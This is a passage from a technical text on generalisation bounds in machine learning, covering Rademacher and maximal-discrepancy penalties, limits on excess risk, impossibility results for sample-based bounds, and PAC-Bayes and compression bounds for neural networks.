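This method doesn't help with the 1,000 classifiers of the running example. If they err independently about 10% of the time, T averages 0.019 and the certificate is about 0.156, compared with 0.112 from the union bound. It could help more with classes that have a huge number of similar labellings. For the linear classifier with 100 features, counting labellings gives a certificate of 0.448 when the training error is 0.10. If the best linear classifier matched 56% of the random labels, T would be 0.12 and the certificate would be 0.257.

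### Flipping half the labels

Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, analyse a similar penalty that needs no coin flips. They divide the training sample into two halves and find the hypothesis whose error on the first half most exceeds its error on the second. This difference is the maximal discrepancy. Both halves come from the same distribution, so a large discrepancy means that H can fit chance patterns.

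To find the maximal discrepancy, one flips every label in the first half of the sample, leaves the second half alone and runs ERM. An error on a flipped label is a correct answer on the original one, so ERM now favours hypotheses that do badly on the first half and well on the second. If the training error on the altered sample is e, the discrepancy is 1 − 2e. For example, a training error of 0.49 gives a discrepancy of 0.02.

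The proof compares the training sample with a ghost sample of the same size and splits each in half. The largest gap over H between the errors on the full samples is at most the average of the largest gaps for the two pairs of halves. Each pair consists of n/2 ghost examples and n/2 training examples, so its largest gap has the same distribution as the largest gap between the two halves of the training sample, which is the maximal discrepancy. The expected largest gap between the full samples is therefore at most the expected maximal discrepancy.

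The confidence term from the random-label method also applies here, so the certificate in the example is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.037 = 0.157. The published proof splits the failure probability among three events and gives a confidence term of 0.064 instead of 0.037.

Bartlett and colleagues also remove the square-root terms from a bound based on random flips, which improves the rate when the complexity is very small. However, the resulting bound contains the term 13,096/n, so it exceeds 1 for any sample of 13,096 or fewer examples.

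### Why the minimisation must be exact

Both penalties depend on the lowest training error that any member of H can reach on the altered labels. If an optimiser stops at a higher error, the calculated penalty is too small, and this can't be detected from the optimiser's output. Suppose H contains a linear classifier that matches 56% of the random labels, but the optimiser finds only one that matches 52%. The calculation then uses T = 0.04 instead of 0.12, and the supposed certificate is 0.08 too low.

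On the true labels, the optimiser doesn't need to find the minimum, because the certificate covers every member of H. Bartlett and colleagues also point out that their theorem still applies if the algorithm is approximate only because it minimises over a subset of the class, since that subset can be treated as H. This doesn't cover a local search that explores different parts of the class for different labels, because it doesn't minimise over any fixed subset. Using a proven lower limit in place of the minimum error would also keep the certificate valid, because it can only make the penalty larger.

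Exact minimisation is intractable for many classes. Lozano's *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization* cites hardness results that apply even to a three-node neural network. Small changes to a class can also affect how hard minimisation is. Kääriäinen's *Learning Small Trees and Graphs that Generalize* (2004) considers pruning, which simplifies a classifier by removing parts that don't improve its accuracy. Finding the best pruning of a decision tree takes linear time. But for branching programs, which resemble trees except that separate branches can rejoin, an efficient algorithm for even approximately optimal pruning would imply P = NP.

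### Experiments with intervals and decision trees

Lozano tested the random-label penalty on a problem where exact minimisation is fast. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class with complexity d contains every rule that switches between "yes" and "no" at most d times. The true rule had 99 equally spaced switches, and Lozano flipped each training label with probability 0.2. The task was to choose d.

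Lozano compared three ways of choosing d. One minimised the training error plus the random-label penalty, and another used a penalty based on the VC dimension. The third held out 10% of the examples and chose the rule with the fewest errors on them. Lozano ran ten trials at each sample size from 50 to 2,000, in steps of 50.

The random-label penalty led to lower risk than the VC penalty for samples of up to about 1,300 examples, and the risks were almost equal after that. It performed much like the holdout method up to about 900 examples and better on larger samples. With 1,000 examples, it selected about 100 switches, close to the correct number, while the VC penalty selected fewer. The random-label penalty followed the true gap between risk and training error more closely over most values of d, but with 2,000 examples the VC penalty was closer for d below about 200, the range that includes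 the correct value.

These results show that the penalty is a good guide for choosing a class, but they don't test it as part of a guaranteed bound on the risk. Lozano added the penalty once, but the symmetrisation inequality requires twice the penalty as Lozano defined it. Lozano also left out the confidence term, which is 0.082 in the formula above for 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

Kääriäinen and Elomaa (2003), in *Rademacher Penalization over Decision Tree Prunings*, applied the method to decision trees that people use in practice. ERM over all possible trees is too hard, so they take one tree as given and let H contain only its prunings. A fast pruning algorithm works upwards from the leaves and replaces a branch with a single leaf when this adds no errors. Running it on relabelled data gives the exact penalty, even though H can be very large. A full binary tree with 64 leaves has about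 210 billion prunings. The examples used to grow the tree can't count towards n in the certificate, because they helped to determine H.

Kääriäinen and Elomaa found that their bounds clearly improved on earlier ones for pruned trees and were non-trivial on real data. *Selective Rademacher Penalization and Reduced Error Pruning of Decision Trees* (Kääriäinen, Malinen and Elomaa, 2004) added a version that considers only prunings with high accuracy on the examples used to grow the tree. Kääriäinen's thesis describes the results as perhaps "almost tight enough to be useful in practice". *The State of Tight Bounds* also lists these bounds among those that "almost work", and recommends held-out examples for judging a finished predictor.

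### Limits on L* and on excess risk

Suppose a certificate shows that a spam filter has a risk of at most 0.106. Its excess risk could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.106, depending on L*, the risk of the best filter in H. Testing every member of H is impossible for most classes, but ERM's training error gives a lower limit on L*.

The argument uses one half of Sutherland's decomposition of excess risk. The training error of ĥ is at most that of the fixed hypothesis h*, which is unlikely to be far above L*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

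L* ≥ L̂(ĥ) − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

No union bound is necessary, so this limit holds for a class of any size.

For an upper limit, L* is at most L(ĥ), and a holdout bound limits L(ĥ). If each limit may fail with probability δ/2, subtracting one from the other gives

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ (held-out error − training error) + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

The excess risk is therefore at most the observed gap between held-out and training error, plus two terms for sampling error. A uniform deviation bound, such as the union bound for a finite class, can replace the holdout bound, so that every example can be used for training.

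The next table shows this calculation for the running example. It uses exact binomial limits with δ = 0.05 in total and assumes a training error of 0.098 and a held-out error of 0.100.

| Use of the labelled examples | Lower limit on L* | Upper limit on L(ĥ) and L* | Excess risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 for training, union bound | 0.0922 | 0.1106 | 0.018 |
| 9,000 for training, 1,000 held out | 0.0919 | 0.1203 | 0.028 |
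| 5,000 for training, 5,000 held out | 0.0899 | 0.1087 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 for training, 10,000 held out | 0.0922 | 0.1060 | 0.014 |

All four values are well below the classical bound of 0.046. With only 10,000 labelled examples in total, the union bound is slightly tighter than the holdout bound from an even split, because H has only 1,000 members. For richer classes, the holdout bound is clearly tighter. Suppose a linear classifier with 100 features has a training error of 0.095 on 10,000 examples and an error of 0.105 on another 10,000. The holdout bound on its excess risk is then 0.022, while the VC bound is 0.363.

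The uniform deviation bound can't raise the lower end of the range for excess risk above zero. Showing that ĥ is worse than the best hypothesis would require an upper limit on L* that is below L(ĥ). The bound's upper limit on L* is the lowest training error plus t. Because ĥ has the lowest training error, this is also the bound's upper limit on L(ĥ), so it is at least L(ĥ) whenever the bound is correct.

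A positive lower limit on the excess risk requires a specific member of H that does better than ĥ. Suppose a developer picks another filter from H before looking at the held-out messages, and it disagrees with ĥ on 300 of the 10,000. If ĥ is wrong on 200 of these and the other filter on 100, the excess risk of ĥ is at least about 0.007 with 95% confidence.

The upper limit on excess risk requires exact minimisation of the training error on the true labels. An optimiser that stops early can leave a training error above that of h*, so we can't conclude that L* is near 0.05 because a network reaches a training error of 0.05 by gradient descent. The limit is also uninformative when H can fit every labelling. For the class of the first network in the random-label experiments, whose test error was 14.3%, L* could be anywhere from 0 to 0.149. With coin-flip labels, the limit would be about 0.5,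 although the true excess risk is 0.

### Estimating L* for large models

Wu and Yang (2026) prove in *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning* that the lower limit on L* also extends to unbounded losses, such as squared error with Gaussian noise. Its main term is σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the best predictor's loss. The limit does not depend on the number of parameters or input features.

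Wu and Yang propose this as a quick test of whether a model is inadequate for a task. If σ² is 0.09, about 5,400 examples are enough to show with 95% confidence that L* is at most 0.01 below the minimum training loss. If the minimum is large on a sample of that size, the model class almost certainly can't do the task well, and more data won't help. But a large network can usually fit 5,400 examples perfectly, and then the test is uninformative.

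Their upper limit on L*, which also uses only the training sample, needs far more data. For precision ε, the sample size must be well above D/ε², where D is the box dimension of the class. This dimension measures how quickly the number of small balls needed to cover the class grows as the balls shrink. If the loss varies smoothly with the parameters, D is at most the number of parameters. With a million parameters and ε = 0.05, a guarantee based on the parameter count would need at least 400 million examples, ignoring constants. A holdout bound gives an upper limit with far fewer examples, but that limit can't be lower than the risk of the predictor tested, except by chance.

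In linear regression, one can estimate L* without first finding a good predictor. Kong and Valiant showed in 2018 that this can take far fewer examples than learning does. Suppose the d features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome y also has mean 0 and variance 1. Let β be the weight vector of the best linear predictor. It explains a share ‖β‖² of the variance of y, so L* = 1 − ‖β‖². For two different examples, the product

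y₁ y₂ (x₁ · x₂)

has expected value ‖β‖². A single product is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about √d, but n examples provide about n²/2 pairs. Averaging over all the pairs reduces the main error to about √(2d)/n, which is small once n is well above √d.

With a million features and 50,000 examples, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03. Learning accurate weights would generally take on the order of a million examples. When the features have unknown correlations, the estimate needs more data, though Kong and Valiant prove that the number of examples can still grow more slowly than the number of features.

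## What no bound from the training sample can do

A bound calculated from the training sample may be loose because its proof is wasteful, in which case a better proof would tighten it. It may also be loose because the sample contains too little information to determine the risk, which no proof can fix. Two impossibility theorems describe when this happens. One covers bounds that use only the losses of H on the training points, and the other covers bounds that may also use H itself and the learned hypothesis.

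### Estimating local complexity from the sample

ERM's fast rates depend on the complexity of the hypotheses near h*. Bartlett, Mendelson and Philips (2010) show in *On the Optimality of Sample-Based Estimates of the Expectation* how to estimate this complexity from data, even though finding those hypotheses seems to require the unknown distribution.

The proof groups the excess-loss functions, together with scaled-down copies, by their expected value r. Let C(r) be the expected largest gap between r and the sample average within the group, and let r* be the smallest r for which C(r) is at most r/4. When r is above r*, very probably every function in the group has a sample average of at least r/2. ERM can't choose a hypothesis with such an excess loss, because the average excess loss of ĥ on the sample is never positive. So the excess risk of ERM is at most the larger of r* and a term of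 order n^(−1/(2−β)).

Nobody can observe which functions have expected value r. But above r* their sample averages lie between r/2 and 3r/2, and one can calculate sample averages. The estimation algorithm uses this:

1. For a trial value of r, collect all functions whose sample average lies in a range proportional to r.
2. Calculate the Rademacher complexity of this collection on the sample, and convert it into an upper limit on C(r).
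3. Compare the limit with r/4, and adjust r by binary search until the two match.

With high probability, ERM's excess risk is at most the final value. This bound is not yet a practical certificate, because the analyst has to supply β and B, the proof leaves several constants unspecified, and the excess losses involve h*, which is unknown in agnostic problems.

### A bound that stays constant while the excess risk falls

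Bartlett and colleagues then construct a class for which r* is far too large. In terms of losses, we can picture it as follows. The best hypothesis h* has a loss of 1 on every input, and the losses of the others lie between 0 and 2. For any n training points, H contains

- a hypothesis with an excess risk of 1/4 that has the same loss as h* on all n points, and
- a hypothesis with an excess risk of 1/n that has a loss of 0 on all n points.

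r* is 1/4 for every n of at least 5, because a hypothesis with an excess risk of 1/4 can do as well as h* on the sample. ERM never chooses that hypothesis, because others have lower empirical risk. For large n, ERM's excess risk is at most c/n with high probability, for some constant c. The bound is loose because r* depends only on whether a hypothesis can do as well as h* on the sample, while ERM compares it with every other member of H.

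An analyst who knew the distribution could prove the 1/n rate for this class. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether the rate can be found from data alone.

### Two classes that look the same on every sample

Their answer uses two classes, here called A and B. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and again let h* have a loss of 1 everywhere. For each whole number k, cut the interval into k² + 3k equal pieces. Both classes contain h* and, for every k, all hypotheses with the following numbers of pieces at each loss:

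| Class | Pieces with loss 0 | Pieces with loss 1 | Pieces with loss 2 | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | k | k² | 2k | 1/(k + 3) |
| B | k | k | k² + k | k/(k + 3) |

For k = 10,000, the excess risk is 0.0001 in class A and 0.9997 in class B. The argument has four steps:

1. For any n distinct points, choose k to be at least n and large enough to put the points in different pieces. Both classes then contain a hypothesis for every pattern of the losses 0, 1 and 2 on those points, so the classes look identical on every finite sample.
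2. In both classes, ERM outputs a hypothesis with a loss of 0 on every training point.
3. In class A, with high probability only hypotheses with k of order n or more can achieve this, so ERM's excess risk is at most c/n. In class B, it is always at least 1/4.
4. A bound that depends only on losses on the sample has the same value for both classes. It must be at least 1/4 to be valid for B, so it is also at least 1/4 for A.

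The random-label penalty and the maximal discrepancy both depend only on how H behaves on the sample, so this limit applies to bounds based on them.

The weak premise is that the bound may not use anything besides the training sample. Analysts usually know their hypothesis class, and Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the learned function is enough to tell A from B. They respond with a larger family of classes, in which the hypotheses for each k may be of either type. The learned function then reveals the type for only one k, so the rate at other sample sizes remains unknown. This preserves the claim about rates, but it doesn't rule out an accurate bound for the function that ERM has produced, which is what a user normally wants.

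### Estimability

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) consider bounds that can depend on the class H, the sample and the learned hypothesis. They call H estimable with accuracy ε if some function of these three is within ε of the risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every algorithm that outputs members of H and every realizable distribution.

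Estimability is almost equivalent to the existence of a uniformly tight bound, one close to the risk for every algorithm and distribution. A valid bound that is never more than ε too high is an estimate with accuracy ε. Conversely, adding ε to such an estimate gives a valid bound that is at most 2ε too high.

Their theorem says that if H has a large VC dimension d and n is at most d/2, no estimate is accurate to better than about 1/8. The proof compares two learners, both of which fit the training data perfectly:

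1. Take d equally likely points that H shatters and let fair coins decide their true labels, as in the proof that classes of infinite VC dimension are not learnable. The problem is again realizable.
2. A lucky learner happens to favour the true labelling and outputs it whenever it fits the sample. It always fits, so this learner's risk is 0.
3. A random learner picks at random among the labellings that fit the sample. It has to guess the labels of at least half the points, so its risk is about 1/4 or more.
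4. Given the sample, the true labelling is equally likely to be any of those that fit. The random learner's output has exactly the same distribution, so the sample and the hypothesis don't reveal which learner produced them.
5. The correct estimate is 0 for the lucky learner and at least about 1/4 for the random one. Any single value is wrong by at least about 1/8 for one of them.

The estimate therefore fails for at least one of the two learners on about half of all samples or more. For general n up to d/2, the limit on accuracy is (d − n)/(4d), which approaches 1/4 when d is much larger than n. Repeated draws raise the limit slightly above this value. With d = 20,000 and n = 10,000, the sample misses about 12,100 points, so the random learner's risk is about 0.30 and the limit is 0.15.

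The proof also shows that, with δ = 0.05, a valid upper bound that covers the random learner must be at least about 1/4 on 95% of samples. Its values have the same distribution for the lucky learner, whose risk is 0, so the bound is loose for that learner. A network whose inductive bias suits natural images resembles the lucky learner, but that bias can't make a bound of this kind any smaller.

Margin bounds show the effect in a simple case. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, a flat boundary separates the two labels, and the learner favours that boundary. The learner's risk and generalisation gap are both zero, but some training points lie very close to the boundary, so the margin is tiny and the bound is large.

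Gastpar and colleagues argue that the theorem also covers VC and Rademacher bounds, norm bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed preference, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. The theorem applies only when the class is rich compared with the sample. If networks can fit every labelling of 50,000 images, it applies to samples of up to 25,000 drawn from those images. It doesn't apply to the linear classifier with 100 features and 10,000 examples, where d is only 101.

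### Why the result covers the agnostic case

The proof uses only realizable distributions. An agnostic bound must hold for these too, so if no bound is tight on all of them, no agnostic bound is tight on all distributions. Since L* is 0 for the realizable distributions, excess risk equals risk, and the theorem limits estimates of excess risk in the same way.

### Bounds that also know the algorithm

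Knowing the algorithm can help in estimating its risk from the training sample. If the algorithm ignores the data, for example, its training error is a good estimate. For algorithms that learn from the data, Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well its risk can be estimated.

If n is too small for any algorithm to learn every function in H, an algorithm that does well on one group of functions must do badly on some others. If both groups often produce the same samples, no estimate computed from the sample can show whether the algorithm has succeeded, even if the estimate uses a full description of the algorithm.

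A parity function selects some positions in a string of bits and returns "yes" if an odd number of them contain a 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. So if the strings are uniformly random and the true rule is a parity function, that function has a risk of 0 and every other parity function has a risk of 0.5.

For strings of 100 bits and 99 training examples, each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, about which positions the true function selects. With probability 0.58 the equations are independent, and exactly two parity functions fit them. If all parity functions were equally likely beforehand, these two are equally likely now. ERM outputs one of them according to its tie-breaking rule, so its risk is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. Any estimate of that risk from the sample is therefore wrong by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.29,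 even if the rule is known. Gastpar and colleagues raise this probability to 0.32 for deterministic learners that favour a suitable set of parity functions.

A learner that always answers "no" is easy to assess because its risk is exactly 0.5 unless the true function selects no positions. The trade-off is that it learns nothing.

The uncertainty is greater with more labels. If the functions add digits modulo 11 instead of bits modulo 2, a wrong function errs on 10/11 of the inputs. Estimates of the corresponding learners' risk are wrong by at least 0.45 with probability at least 0.4. By comparison, a coin flip between "risk 0" and "risk 0.91" would be wrong half the time.

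The problem also occurs for ERM over a finite class. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, give an example that amounts to choosing among 2ⁿ + 1 classifiers, one of which is perfect while the others guess at random. With n = 10 examples, there are 1,025 classifiers. With probability 0.37, exactly one of the guessers gets all ten labels right, and nothing in the sample distinguishes it from the perfect classifier. ERM's risk is then equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. This kind of failure needs a class whose size is exponential in n, and the running example's class is far smaller, with 1,000 classifiers for 10,000 examples.

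### When the training sample is enough

Many algorithms avoid the trade-off because they are stable. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tight bound exists if removing a block of examples barely changes the algorithm's loss. One can train on the remaining examples and test on the block. Because the algorithm is stable, the result also estimates the loss of the classifier trained on all the examples.

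They also give a new impossibility result for algorithms that favour certain subsets of H. Estimates for these algorithms are wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6 when n is at most √d/10. With 10,000 examples, the result therefore applies only if the VC dimension d is at least 10 billion.

Even when the training error is useless, other statistics of the same sample may give a good estimate of the true error. Feldman and colleagues study a learner that trains a base classifier and then memorises the correct labels of all training examples, assuming that each message has a fixed label. Its training error is always zero. It errs only on messages that are absent from the sample and that the base classifier gets wrong. They estimate the probability of such a message by the fraction of training messages that occur exactly once and that the base classifier gets wrong. If there are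 500 of these among 10,000 messages, the estimate is 0.05. When the base classifier comes from a class of VC dimension d, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most of order d ln(n/d)/n.

*Learning by Compression* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a learner draws the smallest convex region around points sampled from a circle and errs whenever a new point falls outside it. The learner's training error is always 0 and its risk is always 1. The number of points needed to reconstruct the region, divided by the sample size, equals this risk, because every sampled point is a corner of the region.

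No general test yet identifies which algorithms have accurate estimates. Feldman and colleagues list finding one as the most fundamental open problem in their framework.

### Uniform tightness and fresh examples

The theorems rule out bounds that are tight for all algorithms and distributions, but they don't show that a given bound is loose for a particular algorithm and distribution. For instance, a PAC-Bayes bound can be informative when the preference fixed in advance suits the data. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which distributions or algorithms a bound is meant for.

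Their result about how often estimates fail averages over all labellings of the shattered points, and nearly all labellings of a set of photographs are meaningless. Failure on half of these problems is therefore weak evidence of how often a bound fails on problems that people care about. The theorem is more informative about what bounds can explain. If a bound depends only on the class, the sample and the hypothesis, it can't explain why a lucky learner succeeds, because a random learner could have produced the same hypothesis from the same sample.

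Testing on fresh examples removes the difficulty. A classifier with a risk of 1/4 gets 20 new examples right with probability 0.3%, so a test on 20 examples would almost always distinguish the lucky learner from the random one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the estimate uses data that the learner never saw. Gastpar and colleagues regard such a test as a measurement after the fact that gives little insight into why an algorithm works, but it is enough for someone who only needs to know the error rate.

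### What the 95% refers to

People can misread even a valid and tight bound. Suppose a bound guarantees that training error and risk differ by more than 0.05 on at most 5% of samples, and the training error is 0.02. The 5% refers to all samples, and the failure rate among those with a training error of 0.02 could be much higher, so it doesn't follow that the risk is below 0.07 with 95% probability. According to a reader's comment on *The State of Tight Bounds*, the statistician Radford Neal made this point in a tutorial.

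Langford agrees in the same discussion and adds that holdout bounds have this property too. Suppose a laboratory tests classifiers on 100 held-out examples each, with δ = 0.05, and every classifier it receives is guessing at random. The exact binomial limit is below 0.5 only when a classifier makes 41 errors or fewer, as 4.4% of them do. The bound therefore fails no more often than δ allows, but every limit below 0.5 is false. If half of the classifiers instead had a risk of 0.3, with the other half still guessing, only about 4% of those with 41 errors or fewer would be guessing. The probability that the bound fails, given the observed error, depends on which classifiers people submit, and the bound makes no assumption about that.

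Langford advises against interpreting bounds in this way. He defends them with the example of a manager who delegates a learning problem. An employee's report that a model fits the data well proves little, because the model may have memorised the data. A bound gives the manager a check that is rarely wrong over many projects.

Other readers describe an insurance company that uses a VC bound to set premiums for policies that pay out when a classifier's test error exceeds its training error by more than a set amount. If the company sells policies after training, it loses money, because clients train very simple models and only those who happen to get a low training error buy insurance. Langford replies that the company can survive if it sells the policies before anyone draws the training examples. Because of the same selection effect, a developer who publishes only the favourable certificates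 can't claim a 5% failure rate for them.

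## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds for neural networks and language models

No bound calculated from the training sample can be tight for every algorithm and distribution. Such a bound can still be informative if the analyst fixes a preference among the hypotheses in advance and the learner then picks a preferred one. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds work this way, and they make up most of the non-vacuous guarantees that researchers have calculated from training data for large neural networks.

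### A union bound with unequal weights

The union bound for a finite class divides the failure probability δ equally, so each of 1,000 classifiers may fail with probability δ/1,000. The shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, the analyst can give each hypothesis a weight P(h), as long as the weights add up to at most 1. If each h may fail with probability δP(h), the total is still at most δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

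L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

One way to choose the weights is to fix a binary code in which no codeword is the beginning of another, such as 0, 10 and 11. A hypothesis whose codeword has C(h) bits gets the weight 2 to the power of −C(h). These weights can't add up to more than 1, because each is the probability that a run of fair coin flips begins with that codeword, and no run can begin with two of them. The result is the Occam bound:

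L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

In the running example, ten bits are enough to identify any of the 1,000 classifiers, and the penalty is 0.022, the same as with equal shares. Suppose the analyst expects the learner to choose one particular classifier and gives it a two-bit codeword. The other 999 then need only 11 bits each. The penalty falls to 0.015 for the expected classifier and rises only to 0.023 for the others. Any code fixed in advance gives a valid bound, but the bound is small only if the learner's output has a short codeword.

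### How many bits a model may use

Take a two-class problem with 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a model that makes no training errors. The Occam bound stays below 0.5 as long as the model's codeword has at most 7,209 bits. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful when there are no errors. As in the realizable case, we can instead set (1 − ε)ⁿ equal to this hypothesis's share of δ and solve for the risk ε, which gives

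L(h) ≤ 1 − exp(−(C(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n)

This bound stays below 0.5 up to 9,995 bits, or almost exactly one bit per example. The limit makes sense because a model with n bits could store all n labels, so zero training error would be no evidence of learning. With K classes the limit is about log₂ K bits per example. Useful guarantees need much smaller models. Certifying a risk of 0.05 in this example requires a codeword of at most 735 bits, or about 92 bytes.

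A network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes up 32 million bits. Without compression, the bound would be vacuous for any two-class sample with fewer than 32 million examples.

### From one hypothesis to a distribution

An exact code must record every digit of every weight, even though small changes to a network's weights often leave its predictions unchanged. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this requirement by applying to a probability distribution over hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis. The prior P is a distribution fixed before anyone sees the data. The posterior Q is any distribution chosen afterwards. To classify each input, one draws a new hypothesis from Q. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but P need not describe anyone's beliefs and Q need not follow Bayes' rule.

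The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h))

If Q puts all its weight on one classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the bound matches the Occam bound apart from a small extra term. Suppose P gives 1,000 classifiers equal weight and 100 of them do equally well on the data. The divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, if Q puts all its weight on one of these 100, but only ln 10, or about 2.3, if Q is spread evenly over all of them.

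Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state the standard theorem, which goes back to David McAllester and Andreas Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average L(h) ≤ average L̂(h) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

where both averages are over h drawn from Q. The proof has four steps:

1. For error rates a and b, let kl(a, b) be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. For any fixed h, the quantity exp(n · kl(L̂(h), L(h))) has an expected value of at most 2√n over samples.
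2. P doesn't depend on the sample, so the same limit holds when we also average over h drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, this average over P exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ.
3. For any function f, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under P. Taking f = n · kl(L̂(h), L(h)) limits the average of kl under Q to (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.
4. Because kl is convex, the same limit applies to the kl between the averaged training error and the averaged risk. The square root then follows from the inequality kl(a, b) ≥ 2(a − b)².

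Solving the kl inequality numerically, without the last step, gives a tighter bound when the training error is small.

For networks, P and Q are usually Gaussian distributions over the weights. Suppose the prior for one weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the posterior has the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01. This weight adds 1.8 nats (2.6 bits) to the divergence. If training also moves the mean by 0.1, the divergence rises by another 0.5 nats. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep its prior distribution, in which case it adds nothing to the divergence.

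### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

In 2001 John Langford and Rich Caruana calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units and a few hundred training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained a network in the usual way to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 images. They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian distribution and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent to minimise the bound, using a smooth loss in place of the error count.

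They centred the prior on the random weights where training started. This is valid because those weights do not depend on the data, and it lowers the divergence because training does not have to move every weight far. They chose the prior's variance from a fixed list and accounted for that choice with a union bound.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence | Test error of trained network | Test error with random weights drawn from Q | Bound |
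|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 5,977 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | vacuous |

For the smallest network, the divergence is about 7,400 bits, or less than 0.02 bits per weight. With random labels, it is 5.3 bits per training image, well above the limit of one. So this bound distinguishes real labels from random ones, which no bound based on the VC dimension can do.

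The bound is about five times the actual error. It applies only to the network that draws its weights at random from Q, and that network's test error is about twice that of the original trained network. Dziugaite and Roy point out that the trained weights lie well inside the region that Q covers, but this doesn't extend the bound to the trained network.

### Compressing a trained network

Compression makes the Occam bound directly usable. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) shortened each network's encoding with methods developed to fit networks onto small devices. For MNIST with all ten digits, they trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network with 431,000 weights, and removed all but 1.5% of the weights. They then rounded each remaining weight to one of 16 values and encoded their positions efficiently, which reduced the network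 from 168 KiB to 8.1 KiB.

They then added random noise to the remaining weights, which hardly affected accuracy. Because the noise does so little harm, a PAC-Bayes argument reduces the effective size by another 1.9 KiB, to 6.23 KiB. The resulting bound on the error rate was 46%, compared with 90% for random guessing among ten digits. The effective size accounts for nearly all of this bound, since our formula for a model with no training errors gives 45% for 6.23 KiB and 60,000 images.

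Zhou and colleagues compressed a version of MobileNet, a network designed for phones, to an effective size of 350 KiB on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The bound on its error was 96.5%, while the pruned network's validation error was about 40%. The bound is non-vacuous only because random guessing has an error rate of 99.9%. They describe their bounds as far from tight and consider how much better compression would help. If a network with a training error of 10% and a test error of 30% could be compressed to 30 KiB, the kl inequality would give a bound of about 32%.

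They also showed that networks which overfit are harder to compress. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different fractions of the labels randomised, then removed weights. Removing half the weights barely affected any network's training accuracy, but removing more reduced accuracy faster in networks trained with a larger fraction of random labels. They explain this with a companion theorem, which shows that if a learner does much better on training examples than on new ones, its output must contain substantial information about the training set, and this sets a minimum average code length for the output.

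Sanae Lotfi and colleagues improved both bounds in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They restricted training to a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and chose the degree of compression that gave the smallest bound. For MNIST, the compressed size fell from 6.23 KB to 0.38 KB and the bound from 46% to 11.55%. For ImageNet, the size fell from 358 KB to 46.3 KB, but the bound only from 96.5% to 94.1%. The penalty for this smaller size is too small to explain a bound of 94.1%, so the compressed network must misclassify more than half of its training images. Minimising the bound therefore selects a small, inaccurate network over the accurate one that people would use.

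### Priors learned from part of the data

A prior must not depend on the examples used to calculate the bound, but it may depend on other examples. One can therefore train a base model on part of the data, fix it, and calculate the bound on the remaining examples, with a complexity term that counts only later changes to the model.

Suppose a developer has 60,000 examples and a model that takes 3,000 bits to describe from scratch. With δ = 0.05, the Occam penalty is 0.13. If the developer instead trains a base model on 12,000 of the examples and describes the final model as a 300-bit update to it, the penalty falls to 0.047, even though the bound uses only the other 48,000 examples. If the base model is good enough to need no update, the penalty is 0.006 and the certificate is a holdout bound for the base model.

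Bazinet and colleagues came close to this extreme. They trained one set of random-weight networks with software from María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose 2021 work helped to popularise PAC-Bayes certificates for networks. For MNIST, they used 20% of the training set for the base model, and the final network had a test error of 0.82% and a bound of 2.28%. The corresponding figures for the easier two-class task in 2017 were 3.4% and 16.1%. For CIFAR-10, they used 60% or 70% of the training set for the base model and obtained a test error of 11.3% and a bound of 14.0%.

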